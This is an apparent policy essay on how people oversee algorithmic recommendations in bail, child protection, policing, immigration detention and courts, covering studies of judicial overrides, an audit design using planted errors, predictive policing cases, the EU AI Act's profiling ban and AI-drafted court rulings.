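Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, ran this test on about 60 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The judges overrode 18 per cent of all recommendations, including 12 per cent of those to release and more than half of those to detain. As in the New York study, cases were assigned nearly at random, so the researchers could use lenient judges' results to estimate how people detained by stricter judges would have behaved if released.

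The judges did worse than the tool on average. Their overrides raised pretrial misconduct (missed hearings and new arrests) by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. Nearly 70 per cent of the judges would have done better by flipping a coin. Ninety per cent underperformed the tool, and the other 10 per cent beat it.

The stronger and weaker judges overrode the tool at similar rates and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so the court couldn't have told them apart from its override log. They differed in how they used facts that the tool left out. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. They also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they put far more importance on demographic factors such as race, while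 the stronger judges cared more about mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail. These explanations are more tentative than the main result because they come from a small number of judges.

The findings look much worse for judges than those from Dane County, where the judge did better than the county's formula. Differences in procedure may explain some of this. In the mid-Atlantic city, judges generally decide from a written report before a hearing that lasts less than five minutes, and the prosecutor is almost never there, so they have little chance to learn what the report omits. The tools and the formulas for turning scores into recommendations also differ, so neither result shows how well judges decide in general.

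### Better decisions without more agreement

The strongest recent evidence that people can use a score well comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a trial in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022, covering 4,681 children reported as possible victims of abuse or neglect. Teams of about five social workers decided each morning which families to investigate. For about half of the households, chosen at random, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the chance that the agency would remove the child from home within two years. The score summarised the family's past records but did not reflect the new allegation.

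Children in the group with the score had 21 per cent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. A combined index of hospital visits linked to maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which is only just statistically significant ($p = 0.046$). The number of children with the most extreme levels of harm fell by 60 per cent, but the researchers hadn't registered that comparison in advance.

The teams achieved this without investigating more families or investigating high-scoring children more often. The gains were largest in complicated cases. The teams' notes suggest that the score changed what they talked about. With the family's history already summarised, they spent more of the discussion on who lived in the home and what had recently changed there. An auditor who measured only how closely decisions tracked the score would probably have concluded that the score had no effect.

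The score also reduced investigations of low-scoring Black children, whom teams without the score investigated at unusually high rates. Only about 4 per cent of the children were Black, so this finding needs to be replicated elsewhere.

Legal and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided alone. Grimon and Mills therefore estimated how automatic decisions would have turned out, and concluded that the teams with the score would probably have done better than the algorithm alone, both in preventing harm and in treating groups fairly. This estimate is less secure than the trial, but it is plausible because the workers had information the tool lacked. State law requires an investigation when a child with no previous record makes a clear allegation of sexual abuse, but a tool that doesn't take the allegation as an input would give that child a low score.

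The conditions were also favourable, because the workers knew exactly what the score left out, had that information in front of them, and had to explain themselves to colleagues. An investigation can also protect a child, whereas cash bail in Dane County seems to have changed the behaviour of very few defendants.

### Why some officials defer and others don't

Judges seem more inclined to ignore risk tools than to obey them, although lawyers often worry about automation bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found no evidence of over-reliance in the studies they reviewed, and Virginia's judges appeared to use the scores less over time. These findings offer some reassurance about judges, but much less about officials with narrower discretion, whom researchers have studied far less. Hausman (2024), cited by Albright, found that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement's release rate fell by half after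 the agency removed release recommendations from its tool. The agency changed the tool's predictions at the same time, so removing the recommendations may not explain the whole drop, but few courts have responded so strongly to a tool.

Blame probably explains some of the difference. If a judge releases a defendant on a tool's advice and the defendant commits a crime, some of the blame goes to whoever designed the tool. Albright argues that Kentucky's recommendations made visible mistakes less damaging to judges in this way. The effect appeared even for people charged with misdemeanours who had no risk factors, for whom a risk score could give a judge no new information. Virginia's tool for sex offenders could only authorise longer sentences, yet sentences fell on average after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score similarly protected judges who wanted to be lenient.

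When the tool recommends detention, a judge who overrides it takes all the blame for what follows, which gives judges a reason to defer. Public attention adds to this pressure. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct rates changed little, so the judges deferred more without deciding better. An audit in October of an election year could therefore give a different answer from one in January.

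Disagreeing with a tool can also take extra time and effort. In the same mid-Atlantic city, the pretrial officers who prepare the reports may recommend departing from the tool only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval. They do so in about 8 per cent of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. Judges, who may depart for any reason, do so in 18 per cent. The two jobs differ in other ways, but staff are likely to agree with a tool more often when their agency requires a form and a signature for every override and nothing for agreement.

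The studies of judges don't strongly support the intuitive idea that workload causes deference. Judges who decide bail in minutes still reject more than half of recommendations to detain. A heavy caseload may matter more when checking the advice means opening several databases, or when the official knows nothing beyond what the tool already used. On this evidence, deference is most likely among junior staff who review long queues of files on paper, must justify only their overrides, and are blamed for only one kind of error. A judge is more likely to ignore the tool's advice when she has wide discretion, information the tool didn't use, and voters who dislike what it recommends.

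### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), argues that requiring a person to supervise a tool can do harm. Green reviewed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the required oversight, because they are poor at recognising when an algorithm is wrong. Green argues that the policies still make it easier for agencies to adopt tools they could not otherwise justify, since an official is supposedly there to catch the errors. When something goes wrong, that official gets the blame instead of the people who chose the tool. Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and submit both to public review.

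The results for bail judges support the first objection. If nearly 70 per cent of a city's judges do worse than chance when they override a tool, letting them override it is a poor safeguard against its mistakes. The second objection is harder to test, because nobody can observe which tools an agency would have rejected if it could not have promised human review.

The Colorado trial is the best evidence that the claim that people can't oversee these tools is too general. Social workers there made good use of information that the tool lacked. But the county had tested the arrangement in a randomised trial, roughly as Green asks, and hardly any agency does this.

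Defenders of oversight can also point to mistakes that no institutional review would find. A panel that approves a risk tool in advance won't discover that a clerk has put another man's conviction in the Kentucky defendant's file, because finding that mistake requires someone to open the file. Besides improving accuracy, a reviewer can listen to the person affected, give reasons and answer for the result. Those benefits don't depend on being more accurate than the algorithm, but a reviewer who approves each case with one click provides none of them.

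Refusing a tool also has drawbacks, because the alternative is usually an unaided official, and New York's unaided judges made many errors. Green's argument is most persuasive as a rule about the burden of proof. An agency shouldn't count its reviewers as a safeguard until it has checked that they catch mistakes, which it can do at modest expense.

### An audit an agency could run

Suppose an agency's software recommends suspending or continuing benefit payments, and officials confirm or reject each recommendation. The agency can begin by hiding the recommendation in a random selection of cases, as Dane County did, and comparing the agreement rates. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, it needs about

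$$n = 7.85\times\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

cases in each group, where $p_1$ is the agreement rate without the recommendation and $p_2$ the rate with it. It should report the two kinds of recommendation separately, because high agreement on continuing payments can conceal blind acceptance of suspensions.

An official who sees recommendations in half of their cases may learn the tool's patterns and apply them to the other half, which would make its influence look smaller than it is. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) used simulations based on the Dane County data to study how the design of such experiments affects their results. To avoid this problem, an audit can have some officials work without recommendations throughout. It can also have officials record a provisional decision before they see the recommendation. This shows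 who changed their mind and in which direction, but committing to a decision first may make officials less willing to change it, so this method doesn't measure how they normally work.

The agency can then give officials wrong recommendations on purpose to test whether they catch the mistakes. This has happened by accident in courts, where officials miscalculated the sentences recommended by guidelines. Albright cites a study of these errors by Bushway, Owens and Piehl (2012), which found that recommendations that were too high or too low still affected the sentences.

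A deliberate test must not harm anyone. The safest method is to take closed files, remove the names, change the recommendation and add them to the ordinary queue, while blocking any decision on them from taking effect. A court can't hold a hearing without a real defendant, so it would have to run the test on paper, as a separate exercise. Officials should know that the agency runs such tests, but not which files are tests. Knowing this may make them more careful than usual, in which case the results will overstate how careful they normally are.

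The errors should be ones that a careful reader of the file could find, such as a conviction that belongs to someone else, income counted twice, or a recommendation to suspend that contradicts the evidence. A prediction that later turns out to be wrong doesn't qualify, because the official had no way of knowing. Some errors should favour the claimant and others should go against them. The agency also needs test files with correct recommendations. Rejecting 80 per cent of the wrong recommendations shows that an official is finding errors if they reject only 5 per cent of the correct ones, but not if they reject 80 per cent of those too.

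| What the agency wants to know | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| **Influence:** whether seeing the recommendation raises agreement from 70 to 80 per cent | About 290 with it and 290 without |
| **Smaller influence:** whether it raises agreement from 70 to 75 per cent | About 1,250 with it and 1,250 without |
| **Error detection:** the share of planted errors that officials catch, to within 10 percentage points | About 100 planted errors |
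| **Outcomes:** whether giving judges a tool cuts new arrests from 28 to 26 per cent | About 7,700 with it and 7,700 without |

If officials catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the true rate is probably between 71 and 87 per cent. This range assumes that the results are independent, but results from the same official are correlated. If each official gets five planted errors and a fifth of the variation in catching them comes from differences between officials, the agency needs about 180 errors instead of 100 for the same precision. A test of this size can measure an office's catch rate but not an individual official's. Someone who catches eight errors out of ten could have a true rate anywhere from 49 to 94 per cent, so the agency shouldn't discipline or reward anyone on that basis.

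Measuring outcomes requires by far the most cases, which is a reason to be careful with the results from Dane County. The interim data covered about 40 per cent of the trial, so the whole trial had roughly 4,700 cases. Even a trial of that size could not reliably detect a benefit or harm smaller than 3 to 4 percentage points in new arrests. Most agencies will never have enough cases to measure such changes themselves and would have to pool their data with others.

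The custody officer who agreed with 98 of 100 recommendations might still do well in this audit, because a careful reviewer should nearly always agree with software that is nearly always right. If the officer rejected 45 of 50 planted errors, the force would have good evidence that the 98 confirmations came from reading the files. If the officer rejected only two, the software would in practice be making the decisions.

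## Predictive systems in policing and why they rarely act alone

A custody officer reviews people whom police have already arrested, but most predictive systems in policing are used earlier, when police choose which streets to patrol, how closely to protect a victim, or whom to treat as a suspect. The software can't stop or hold anyone, so an officer always carries out the last step. This is weak evidence that the officer made the decision, because the software may in effect have already made it.

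| Output | Human step before any use of force | Usual harm when the output is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Map:** places where crime is likely | A commander assigns patrols, and an officer needs grounds to stop anyone there | Extra police attention on a quiet street |
| **List:** people likely to shoot or be shot | A commander chooses what to do about each name | Repeated visits, and suspicion after nearby crimes |
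| **Victim-risk score:** danger from a known abuser | An officer confirms or raises the level and arranges protection | Too little protection for someone in danger |
| **Face match:** possible identities for a face | An investigator looks for other evidence before an arrest | Arrest of the wrong person |

### Maps that send patrols

Place-based systems use the type, place and time of recorded crimes to estimate where the next ones will happen. PredPol, an American product later renamed Geolitica, marked squares about 500 feet across for each shift. Commanders decided how to use the map, and an officer who drove to a marked square still needed a reason to stop anyone. Because the map showed only places, people had much more to decide than they would with a list of suspects.

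Evidence that such maps reduce crime is mixed. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood (2016), in *Predictions put into practice*, describe two field experiments with conflicting results. In one, patrols that followed the software's map did better than those that followed analysts' maps, but the software's developers helped to write the study. In the other, predicting high-risk blocks did no more to reduce property crime than ordinary maps of past hot spots.

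In Plainfield, New Jersey, journalists compared 23,631 of Geolitica's predictions from 2018 with later crime reports. According to Van Brakel, in *Legal, Ethical, and Social Issues of AI and Law Enforcement in Europe*, fewer than 100 matched a reported crime of the predicted type, a success rate below half a per cent. The software was very poor at locating crimes, but because crime in one small area during one shift is rare, its predictions could still have been better than a random choice of places. Plainfield's police would have needed to make that comparison to know whether the predictions were useful.

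Los Angeles, one of PredPol's earliest customers, stopped using it in April 2020. A year earlier, the police department's inspector general had been unable to establish whether it reduced crime. The police chief cited the budget as the reason for stopping, but Warren and colleagues report that oversight bodies had found limited effectiveness and biased targeting in both PredPol and Operation LASER, a programme that also listed suspected repeat offenders. The department replaced PredPol with "data-informed community-focused policing", which critics think has similar flaws.

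In Germany, researchers evaluating the burglary-prediction software PRECOBS found only moderate effects. Police in Karlsruhe and Stuttgart stopped using it because they had too little crime data for reliable predictions. In February 2026, police in Sarasota, Florida, began a pilot with university researchers to forecast crime and help place patrols, according to 24 Канал's *Камери, алгоритми й поліція*, a Ukrainian news report.

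### Chicago's list of 426 names

In March 2013 the Chicago Police Department gave its district commanders a Strategic Subjects List of 426 people it considered at high risk of gun violence. The first version of the model was built to predict who would be a victim, rather than who would shoot someone. It used two counts for each person: how many people arrested alongside them had later become homicide victims, and how many such victims were one arrest further removed.

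Headquarters staff vetted the names, so some people with high scores never made the list. This let Saunders and colleagues compare listed people with similar people who were left off. Being on the list did not detectably change a person's chance of becoming a shooting or homicide victim. The city's homicide rate was already falling, and the list did not speed up the fall. Three of the 405 homicide victims in the following year were on the list.

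People on the list were 2.88 times as likely as the comparison group to be arrested for a shooting, although this estimate is based on nine arrested people from the list and five from the comparison group. The police explained that they looked through the list for possible suspects after a shooting. If so, they were using a prediction about victims to find offenders, a use nobody had tested.

The list did not determine what police did. Commanders got almost no guidance on using it, and nobody mentioned it in more than two-thirds of the presentations that the researchers watched at management meetings. Officers did record more contacts with the people on it. Fortune (2016) reported that one of the researchers, John Hollywood, blamed the failure more on implementation than on the idea of prediction. The evaluation can't show whether he was right, because only one of the 22 districts offered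 the people on the list a formal intervention. Chicago has since abandoned the list.

A more recent British case suggests that keeping records can be as hard as making predictions. Avon and Somerset Police built at least 23 models, including ones for burglary, missed court dates and missing people. Blogspan's *Predictive Policing* summarises an investigation by WIRED and Liberty Investigates, which reported that the audit firm Eticas had found low accuracy throughout. One burglary model's accuracy stayed below 10 per cent for three years. The auditors couldn't find the source code or the list of variables, so an officer who doubted a score could not have checked what went into it.

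### VioGén and the officers who keep its score

Spain's VioGén estimates the risk that a man will attack his partner or former partner again. Police answer questions about the case, and a formula gives more weight to the answers that research has linked to repeat violence. The officer uses the resulting risk level to choose a set of protective measures. At the lowest levels, police discreetly check on the woman from time to time, and at the highest they give her an alarm button, among other measures.

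The system had 103,461 active cases at the end of January 2026, according to El Periódico de Ceuta's *La protección policial por violencia de género supera los 103.000 casos activos*. About 85 per cent were low risk, 14,566 were medium, 953 high and 25 extreme.

Officers can raise VioGén's risk level by hand, but they kept the automatic result in 95 per cent of cases. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* attributes this figure to a 2014 study, so it describes a much older version of the system. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* concludes from the figure that police are leaving the decision to an algorithm. That conclusion goes further than the evidence, because nobody measured which level officers would have chosen without the score. But the level largely determines how much protection a woman gets, so VioGén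 comes closer to making the decision than Chicago's list did.

The worst error here is a score that is too low. To catch such an error, an officer has to find one of the few dangerous cases among the roughly 88,000 that the system rates as low risk.

Outsiders have struggled to find out how well VioGén works. The Interior Ministry never took up Eticas's offer of a free internal audit, so the firm reverse-engineered the system and interviewed women whose cases had gone through it. Only 35 per cent of the women knew their score. The Markup's *Police are looking to algorithms to predict domestic violence* (2022) notes that Eticas had limited data, and that the more favourable published research came from people who worked on the tool. Sánchez's *Interior se ve obligado a revelar los fallos del sistema* (2026) reports that Spain's transparency council gave the ministry ten days in November 2026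 to disclose the system's technical failures.

The ministry is also revising the questions. El País' *El sistema Viogén ampliará sus indicadores de riesgo* (2026) lists attempted strangulation, assaults during pregnancy and threats to kill the children among the planned additions. Borraz (2026) reports in *El Gobierno ultima nuevos factores de riesgo para VioGén* that the new version was still in preparation in early December and that the next government will have to launch it. Until then, an officer who hears about an attempted strangulation may have to recognise that the score is too low and raise it.

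### Face matches that led to arrests

Police mainly use face recognition in two ways. After a crime, they can compare an image of an unknown person with stored photographs. British forces call this a retrospective search. Live systems compare the faces of people walking past a camera with a watchlist and alert nearby officers to possible matches. In both cases, the software estimates how similar two faces are, and someone has to establish whether they belong to the same person.

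British police run more than 300,000 retrospective facial recognition searches a year. A match is not legal evidence of identification, so an investigator needs something else before making an arrest. HMICFRS's *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, which summarises the police inspectorate's November 2026 report, says that some less experienced investigators didn't always understand this. Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* reports that about a third of officers in a Home Office survey were wrong or unsure about the legal status of a match. Inspectors found only a small number of cases in which officers had relied too heavily on the technology, but few forces keep good enough records to show how often this happens. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports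 that 22 forces sent in incomplete audit figures or none at all.

In the United States, wrong facial recognition matches have put people in jail. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 on suspicion of stealing watches, after a search using blurry shop footage returned his old driving licence photograph. Before the arrest, they had also shown a line-up of photographs to a security contractor, who picked him out but had seen only the same footage, not the theft. Williams spent about 30 hours in custody. Under a 2024 settlement, Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone based only on a face match or a line-up that follows directly from one.

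The line-up failed because it relied on appearance, as many human checks on face recognition do. The software searches millions of photographs for the person who looks most like the suspect. When it picks an innocent person, that person is likely to be a close lookalike, and a witness may well make the same mistake. Evidence that doesn't depend on appearance, such as phone records or proof that the person picked was in another city, is a much better check.

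Wrongful arrests have continued. According to *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026), journalists and campaigners have reported at least three American cases over the past year in which someone spent months in jail after a false match. In each case, police, prosecutors and judges all failed to catch the mistake for months. These cases can't show how often the technology fails, because nobody has a reliable count of searches or arrests.

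An error does less harm with live facial recognition (LFR), because an officer can compare the photograph with the person on the spot. Its use is growing quickly. In *Report calls for national police LFR coordination capability*, Jacques (2025) reports 613 deployments in England and Wales since 2015, three-quarters of them in 2024 and 2025. Avon and Somerset Police (2026) planned its first deployment for 25 November in Bath.

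The number of false alerts officers get depends heavily on the size of the watchlist. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* reports that in laboratory tests of facial recognition software used by Essex Police, about 1 face in 57,000 set off a false alert when the list had 1,800 images, and about 1 in 5,700 when it had 18,000. If 57,000 people walked past, the longer list would produce about ten false alerts instead of one. The software found 89 per cent of listed people in the laboratory, but only 50.7 per cent in a street trial with actors. If ten people on the longer list were in that crowd, officers would get between five and nine correct alerts and about ten false ones, so they would have to be ready to let most of the people they checked go.

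### The detention tool that stopped recommending release

In American policing, predictive systems come closest to making decisions in immigration enforcement. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses the Risk Classification Assessment to score the risk that a person it has arrested will abscond or endanger the public. The tool originally also recommended either detention or release. An officer makes the decision and may depart from the recommendation.

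In 2017 ICE changed the tool's settings so that it could no longer recommend release. Officers in the New York office had been releasing about 47 per cent of the people the tool rated low risk. After the change they released about 3 per cent, according to figures that civil liberties lawyers obtained in a lawsuit. Hausman found that the national release rate fell by half. In 2020 a federal judge ordered the New York office to go back to considering each person individually.

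New York's officers may have been following a policy from their superiors, which the new settings merely reflected, so this may not have been automation bias. The prediction had stopped mattering, because the officials who changed the settings had really made the decision. A person could score low on every measure and still not be recommended for release.

Other tools may leave officers even less to decide. ICE uses software called ELITE to map people it might deport and score how likely each is to be at an address. An ICE officer testified in Oregon that an ELITE lead had prompted a raid, and that he didn't know what data its recommendations were based on. ICE officers also scan faces in the street with an app called Mobile Fortify. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said ICE officials had told him that they treat an apparent match as "definitive",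 and that an officer may ignore a birth certificate if the app identifies its holder as a foreigner. If Thompson's account is right, the app decides a person's status, even though an officer makes the arrest.

### Whether the law requires a human suspicion

One common explanation for why autonomous systems are rare is that the powers to arrest and search belong to officers, who need grounds to suspect the particular person in front of them. In England, a constable searching someone for a knife normally needs reasonable grounds to suspect that the search will find one. The US Constitution requires probable cause for an arrest and reasonable suspicion for a brief stop. A forecast of burglaries on a street provides neither, because it applies equally to everyone there.

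A forecast about a named person is also usually too weak to act on alone. The developers of Chicago's list later improved it and reported that 29 per cent of the top 400 people became involved in gun violence, as victims or offenders, within 18 months. That is impressive for a forecast of a rare event, but it works out at about 1 person in 1,900 on any given day, which gives an officer no reason to believe that someone on the list is carrying a gun that day.

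But the requirement is a weaker barrier to automation than it looks, because an officer's grounds don't have to come from a person. The US Supreme Court held in 2013 that an alert from a reliable trained dog can supply probable cause for a search. A lawyer could argue the same for a scanner with a proven record of detecting hidden guns. However, such a scanner would detect a crime in progress, while Chicago's list estimated the chance of something happening in the next year.

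Officers can also justify a stop on other grounds, because American police may stop a driver for any traffic offence, whatever their real motive. Techdirt's *Predictive policing* quotes a September 2026 investigation by 404 Media, which found that Border Patrol units analyse financial activity and other data, then ask local police to pull over drivers who are "not suspected of any specific crime". A broken tail light makes such a stop legal, even though the police were looking for that car because software had flagged it. According to Laperruque, the true reason for such stops came out only through drivers' own inquiries and court proceedings.

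Legislatures can also remove the requirement for individual suspicion. In England, a senior officer who expects serious violence in an area can authorise searches there for a limited time without it. A predictive map could prompt such an authorisation, and the officers carrying out the searches would then need no grounds of their own.

### How a map can confirm itself

Software that predicts crime is trained on recorded crime, which depends partly on where police look. Suppose two neighbourhoods, A and B, each have 100 offences a month. The police have ten patrols, and each patrol discovers 4 per cent of the offences in its area. Last month's records happened to show slightly more crime in A, so the software ranks A first and the commander sends seven patrols there and three to B. Officers then record 28 offences in A and 12 in B. These records appear to confirm the ranking, and the software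 ranks A first again.

It would do so even if B had more offences than A, say 150, because B's three patrols would record only 18 of them, well below A's 28. Adding crimes that residents report changes the outcome. If residents report 30 per cent of offences in each area, and no offence is counted twice, the totals are 58 for A and 63 for B.

| Offences each month | What the records include | Recorded in A | Recorded in B | Ranked first |
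|---|---|---|---|---|
| **100 in A, 100 in B** | Police discoveries | 28 | 12 | A |
| **100 in A, 150 in B** | Police discoveries | 28 | 18 | A |
| **100 in A, 150 in B** | Discoveries and residents' reports | 58 | 63 | B |

Ensign and colleagues, whose 2018 paper Van Brakel cites, call this a runaway feedback loop, in which the software keeps sending police to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate. The danger is greatest for offences such as drug possession, which police mostly discover themselves. It is smaller for burglary, which victims usually report and which most European maps were designed to predict. Even for burglary, reports only partly correct the problem, because people who distrust the police report less.

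A force that records where its patrols went can divide discoveries by the number of patrols, which gives 4 per patrol in A and 6 in B, the true ratio. This fails only if the force sends no patrols to B, because it then learns nothing about B. The loop is therefore a good reason not to let raw arrest data direct patrols. It is a weak argument for requiring a human to make the choice, because a commander who sends officers wherever the same records show the highest numbers will create the same loop.

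### Errors that cost liberty

Mistaken arrests are hard to undo. A court can release someone jailed after a false face match, but it can't give back the months in jail or, in many cases, the job and home they lost. That is a strong reason to require other evidence before an arrest. It is a much weaker reason not to automate the dispatch of patrol cars, where an error wastes an hour of an officer's time and perhaps annoys a few residents.

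Saunders and colleagues make a similar distinction for lists of people. False positives matter a great deal if police respond with surveillance, and less if the result is a cheap and harmless offer of help. Because the same list can lead to either, a force that wants to automate offers of help has to make sure that detectives don't use the list for something else, as they seem to have done in Chicago.

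Inaction can also cause irreversible harm, for example when a woman at serious risk gets no protection because an officer hasn't reviewed her case. An automatic rule could give every high-scoring victim an alarm button straight away and leave an officer to decide only on further measures. False positives would then waste money but do little other harm, so in this case the argument from irreversible errors supports automation.

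### Who answers for an arrest

People also want someone to hold responsible when police use force. Liberty's *Demand Limits on Police AI*, a British campaign page, calls for a named human to be accountable for every AI-assisted decision. An officer can explain an arrest in court, face discipline and learn from a mistake, none of which makes sense for a program.

This doesn't strictly require a person to decide each case. A legislature could make a police force liable for every wrongful stop its software caused, and require the chief officer to answer for the system in public. Victims might do better, since they would no longer have to prove that a particular constable acted unreasonably. But courts would still struggle to judge whether an individual stop was lawful if nobody could give the reason for it.

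Making a person responsible for a decision doesn't guarantee that they can explain it either. The ICE officer in Oregon was in court to answer questions, but he couldn't explain what the recommendation was based on. If the responsible person knows only that the software recommended the decision, the agency has someone to blame but little explanation of why the decision was made.

### What Article 5(1)(d) prohibits

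Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that assess or predict a person's risk of committing a crime "based solely on" profiling that person or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Recital 42 bases the ban on the presumption of innocence, under which authorities should judge people on what they have done, not on features such as nationality, number of children, debts or type of car.

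In Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, "solely" describes how far a decision is automated, while in Article 5(1)(d) of the AI Act it describes what a prediction is based on. A police force therefore can't avoid the AI Act's ban by having an officer approve each prediction if the prediction is based only on profiling. The ban covers decision-support systems as well as decision-making ones, and it prohibits some predictions outright rather than requiring human supervision.

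The ban is also narrow. It does not apply to systems that support a human assessment of whether someone was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. It therefore does not cover software that helps a detective evaluate a suspect whose fingerprints were at the scene. It also generally does not cover maps that score places without assessing individuals.

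The article probably doesn't cover VioGén either, because VioGén starts from reported violence by a particular man. A tool like Chicago's first list is harder to classify. It used arrests of other people to predict victims, whom the article doesn't mention. But if detectives used such a list to work out who was likely to shoot someone, a European court could well consider that use instead of the developers' stated purpose. The police force would then have to show that the predictions were based on more than a profile.

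American law has no national equivalent, though some cities have acted on their own. Santa Cruz, California, one of the first places to try PredPol, banned predictive policing in 2020.

### What better predictions would change

Some of these obstacles are legal and would remain even if the algorithm were perfect. A more accurate profile is still a profile under Article 5(1)(d), and in the EU a statute would still have to authorise an automated decision to detain someone. The requirement of individual suspicion is also legal, but whether a system can meet it depends partly on accuracy. A device that was nearly always right about who was carrying a gun might meet it, but a forecast that someone will probably offend within a year would not, however accurate it became.

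The practical obstacles also differ in how far better software would remove them. Fewer false matches would mean fewer wrongful arrests per search, which would weaken the argument from irreversible errors, but the total number of wrongful arrests might not fall. If a force halves its error rate but runs three times as many searches, it will make 50 per cent more mistakes. Correcting feedback loops requires better data rather than better software. In the example of the two neighbourhoods, a program could predict police records perfectly and still be wrong about where the crime was.

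The demand for someone to answer for a decision hardly depends on the system's accuracy. A person arrested by mistake will want to know why, even if the system makes only one such mistake in a million. This obstacle to letting these systems act alone would weaken if legislatures made agencies clearly liable and gave people a quick way to challenge decisions, and they could do both with today's technology.

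### The case for automating more

The best argument for more automation is the poor record of officers acting without it. Goel, Rao and Shroff (2016), in *Precinct or Prejudice?*, analysed stops in New York City in which officers suspected someone of carrying an illegal weapon. They estimated the chance of finding one from what officers knew before each stop. In more than 40 per cent of stops the chance was below 1 per cent, and black and Hispanic people were especially likely to be stopped on such weak evidence. Police could have found most of the weapons and reduced the racial disparities by making only the 6 per cent of stops most likely to turn up a weapon.

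If the numbers are even roughly right, a statistical rule could have spared hundreds of thousands of people a pointless search. It would also have applied the same standard to a teenager outside public housing and a businessman downtown. Automated enforcement, such as speed cameras, can remove the street encounter and the chance that it turns violent.

Some evidence suggests that maps need not make disparities worse. In a randomised trial in Los Angeles, researchers found no significant difference in the racial make-up of arrests between days when patrols followed PredPol and days when they followed analysts' maps. Some of the researchers had ties to the company. The analysts also worked from much the same crime records, so the trial suggests only that the software was no more biased than ordinary practice, which may itself have been biased.

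Consistency also has a drawback, as ICE's detention tool shows. An agency can change a tool's settings in an afternoon, while changing a thousand officers' habits takes years of training and argument. Whether that speed is an advantage depends on the new settings. A central rule is easier to inspect than officers' hunches, but only if the agency publishes it, and neither Spain's Interior Ministry nor ICE has been eager to do so.

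New York's figures also don't support letting software choose whom to stop. The model relied on what officers had noticed and written down, such as a suspicious bulge in someone's clothing. It had no information about the people they ignored. It could help an officer reject a bad stop they were considering, but it couldn't scan a crowd and pick out the person with a gun.

The findings fit a more limited form of automation, in which an officer needs individual grounds to propose a search and the software can only block it. No one would lose their liberty because of a prediction alone. If the software wrongly predicted a low risk, the police would miss a weapon rather than search someone wrongfully. A rule as strict as the 6 per cent cut-off would miss a substantial minority of the weapons. It would also depend on officers describing honestly what they saw, and they would soon learn which descriptions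 get a search approved.

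## Using AI in courts without handing over the judgment

Judges usually have to explain their decisions in writing, at far greater length than an officer recording a search, and language models can now write those explanations for them. Courts also use software for smaller jobs that leave more of the thinking to the judge. The table lists these uses in order, from the one furthest from the outcome of a case to the one that replaces the judge.

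| Use | What the judge still does | How a mistake could affect the case |
|---|---|---|
| **Transcription** | Hears the witness and decides | The record gives the wrong date for a payment |
| **Search** | Chooses the search terms and reads the results | An important ruling doesn't appear |
| **Summary** | Decides from a shortened version of the file | The summary omits the defendant's second argument |
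| **Suggested precedents** | Compares the case with rulings the software picked | The rulings all favour one side |
| **Draft reasons** | Decides who wins and edits the explanation | The text relies on a point the judge never considered |
| **Proposed result** | Accepts or rejects a result that comes with reasons | The judge accepts a wrong result because the explanation reads well |
| **Automatic determination** | Nothing, unless someone appeals | The losing party has to notice the error |

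A judge who heard the witness has a fair chance of spotting a wrong date in the transcript. An omission from a summary is much harder to spot, because the judge would have to read the whole file, which the summary was meant to avoid. How much an omission matters depends on what the judge uses the summary for. Storey reports in *David Lammy considering bringing AI to the courts* that Sir Brian Leveson, a retired appeal judge who reviewed England's criminal courts, suggested AI summaries of witness statements for case management. A judge who sets aside too little time for a witness because of a poor summary can add more later, but a verdict that relied on the same summary can be corrected only on appeal.

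Software that drafts a judge's reasons begins to settle the case only if it drafts them before the judge has decided. Reasons must explain why one side won, so such a draft also proposes a result, whatever the supplier calls the software. A judge who decides for the claimant and then asks for a draft has at least chosen the result.

### Why editing a ruling differs from writing one

A judge writing a ruling has to reason step by step from the evidence to the result, and sometimes finds that a step is missing. American judges say such an opinion "won't write", and some change their minds as a result. A language model will finish the ruling even when a step is missing. It can also write a persuasive ruling for either the claimant or the defendant, so a well-written draft is poor evidence that the right side won.

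A judge editing a ruling drafted by software can easily correct a clumsy sentence, but will notice that the draft ignores an argument only by remembering the argument or looking for it. Accepting the draft's result is also easier than rejecting it, because accepting takes only a signature and rejecting means starting again. A court could reduce this problem by having the judge record a provisional result before reading the draft, or by having the software draft a ruling for each side.

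In 2026, an English family court had to decide when help with writing becomes authorship. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (2026) describes the case, in which a social worker acting as an expert witness had Microsoft's Copilot generate a whole report from her notes. She maintained that the conclusions were her own, but she had left Copilot's comments in her reports, including one that a version was more likely to withstand cross-examination. The court described a sliding scale from help with presentation to AI authorship, and gave her evidence little weight, partly because her own thinking lacked rigour. Lawyers were able to question her about how she wrote the report, but nobody can cross-examine a judge about a ruling.

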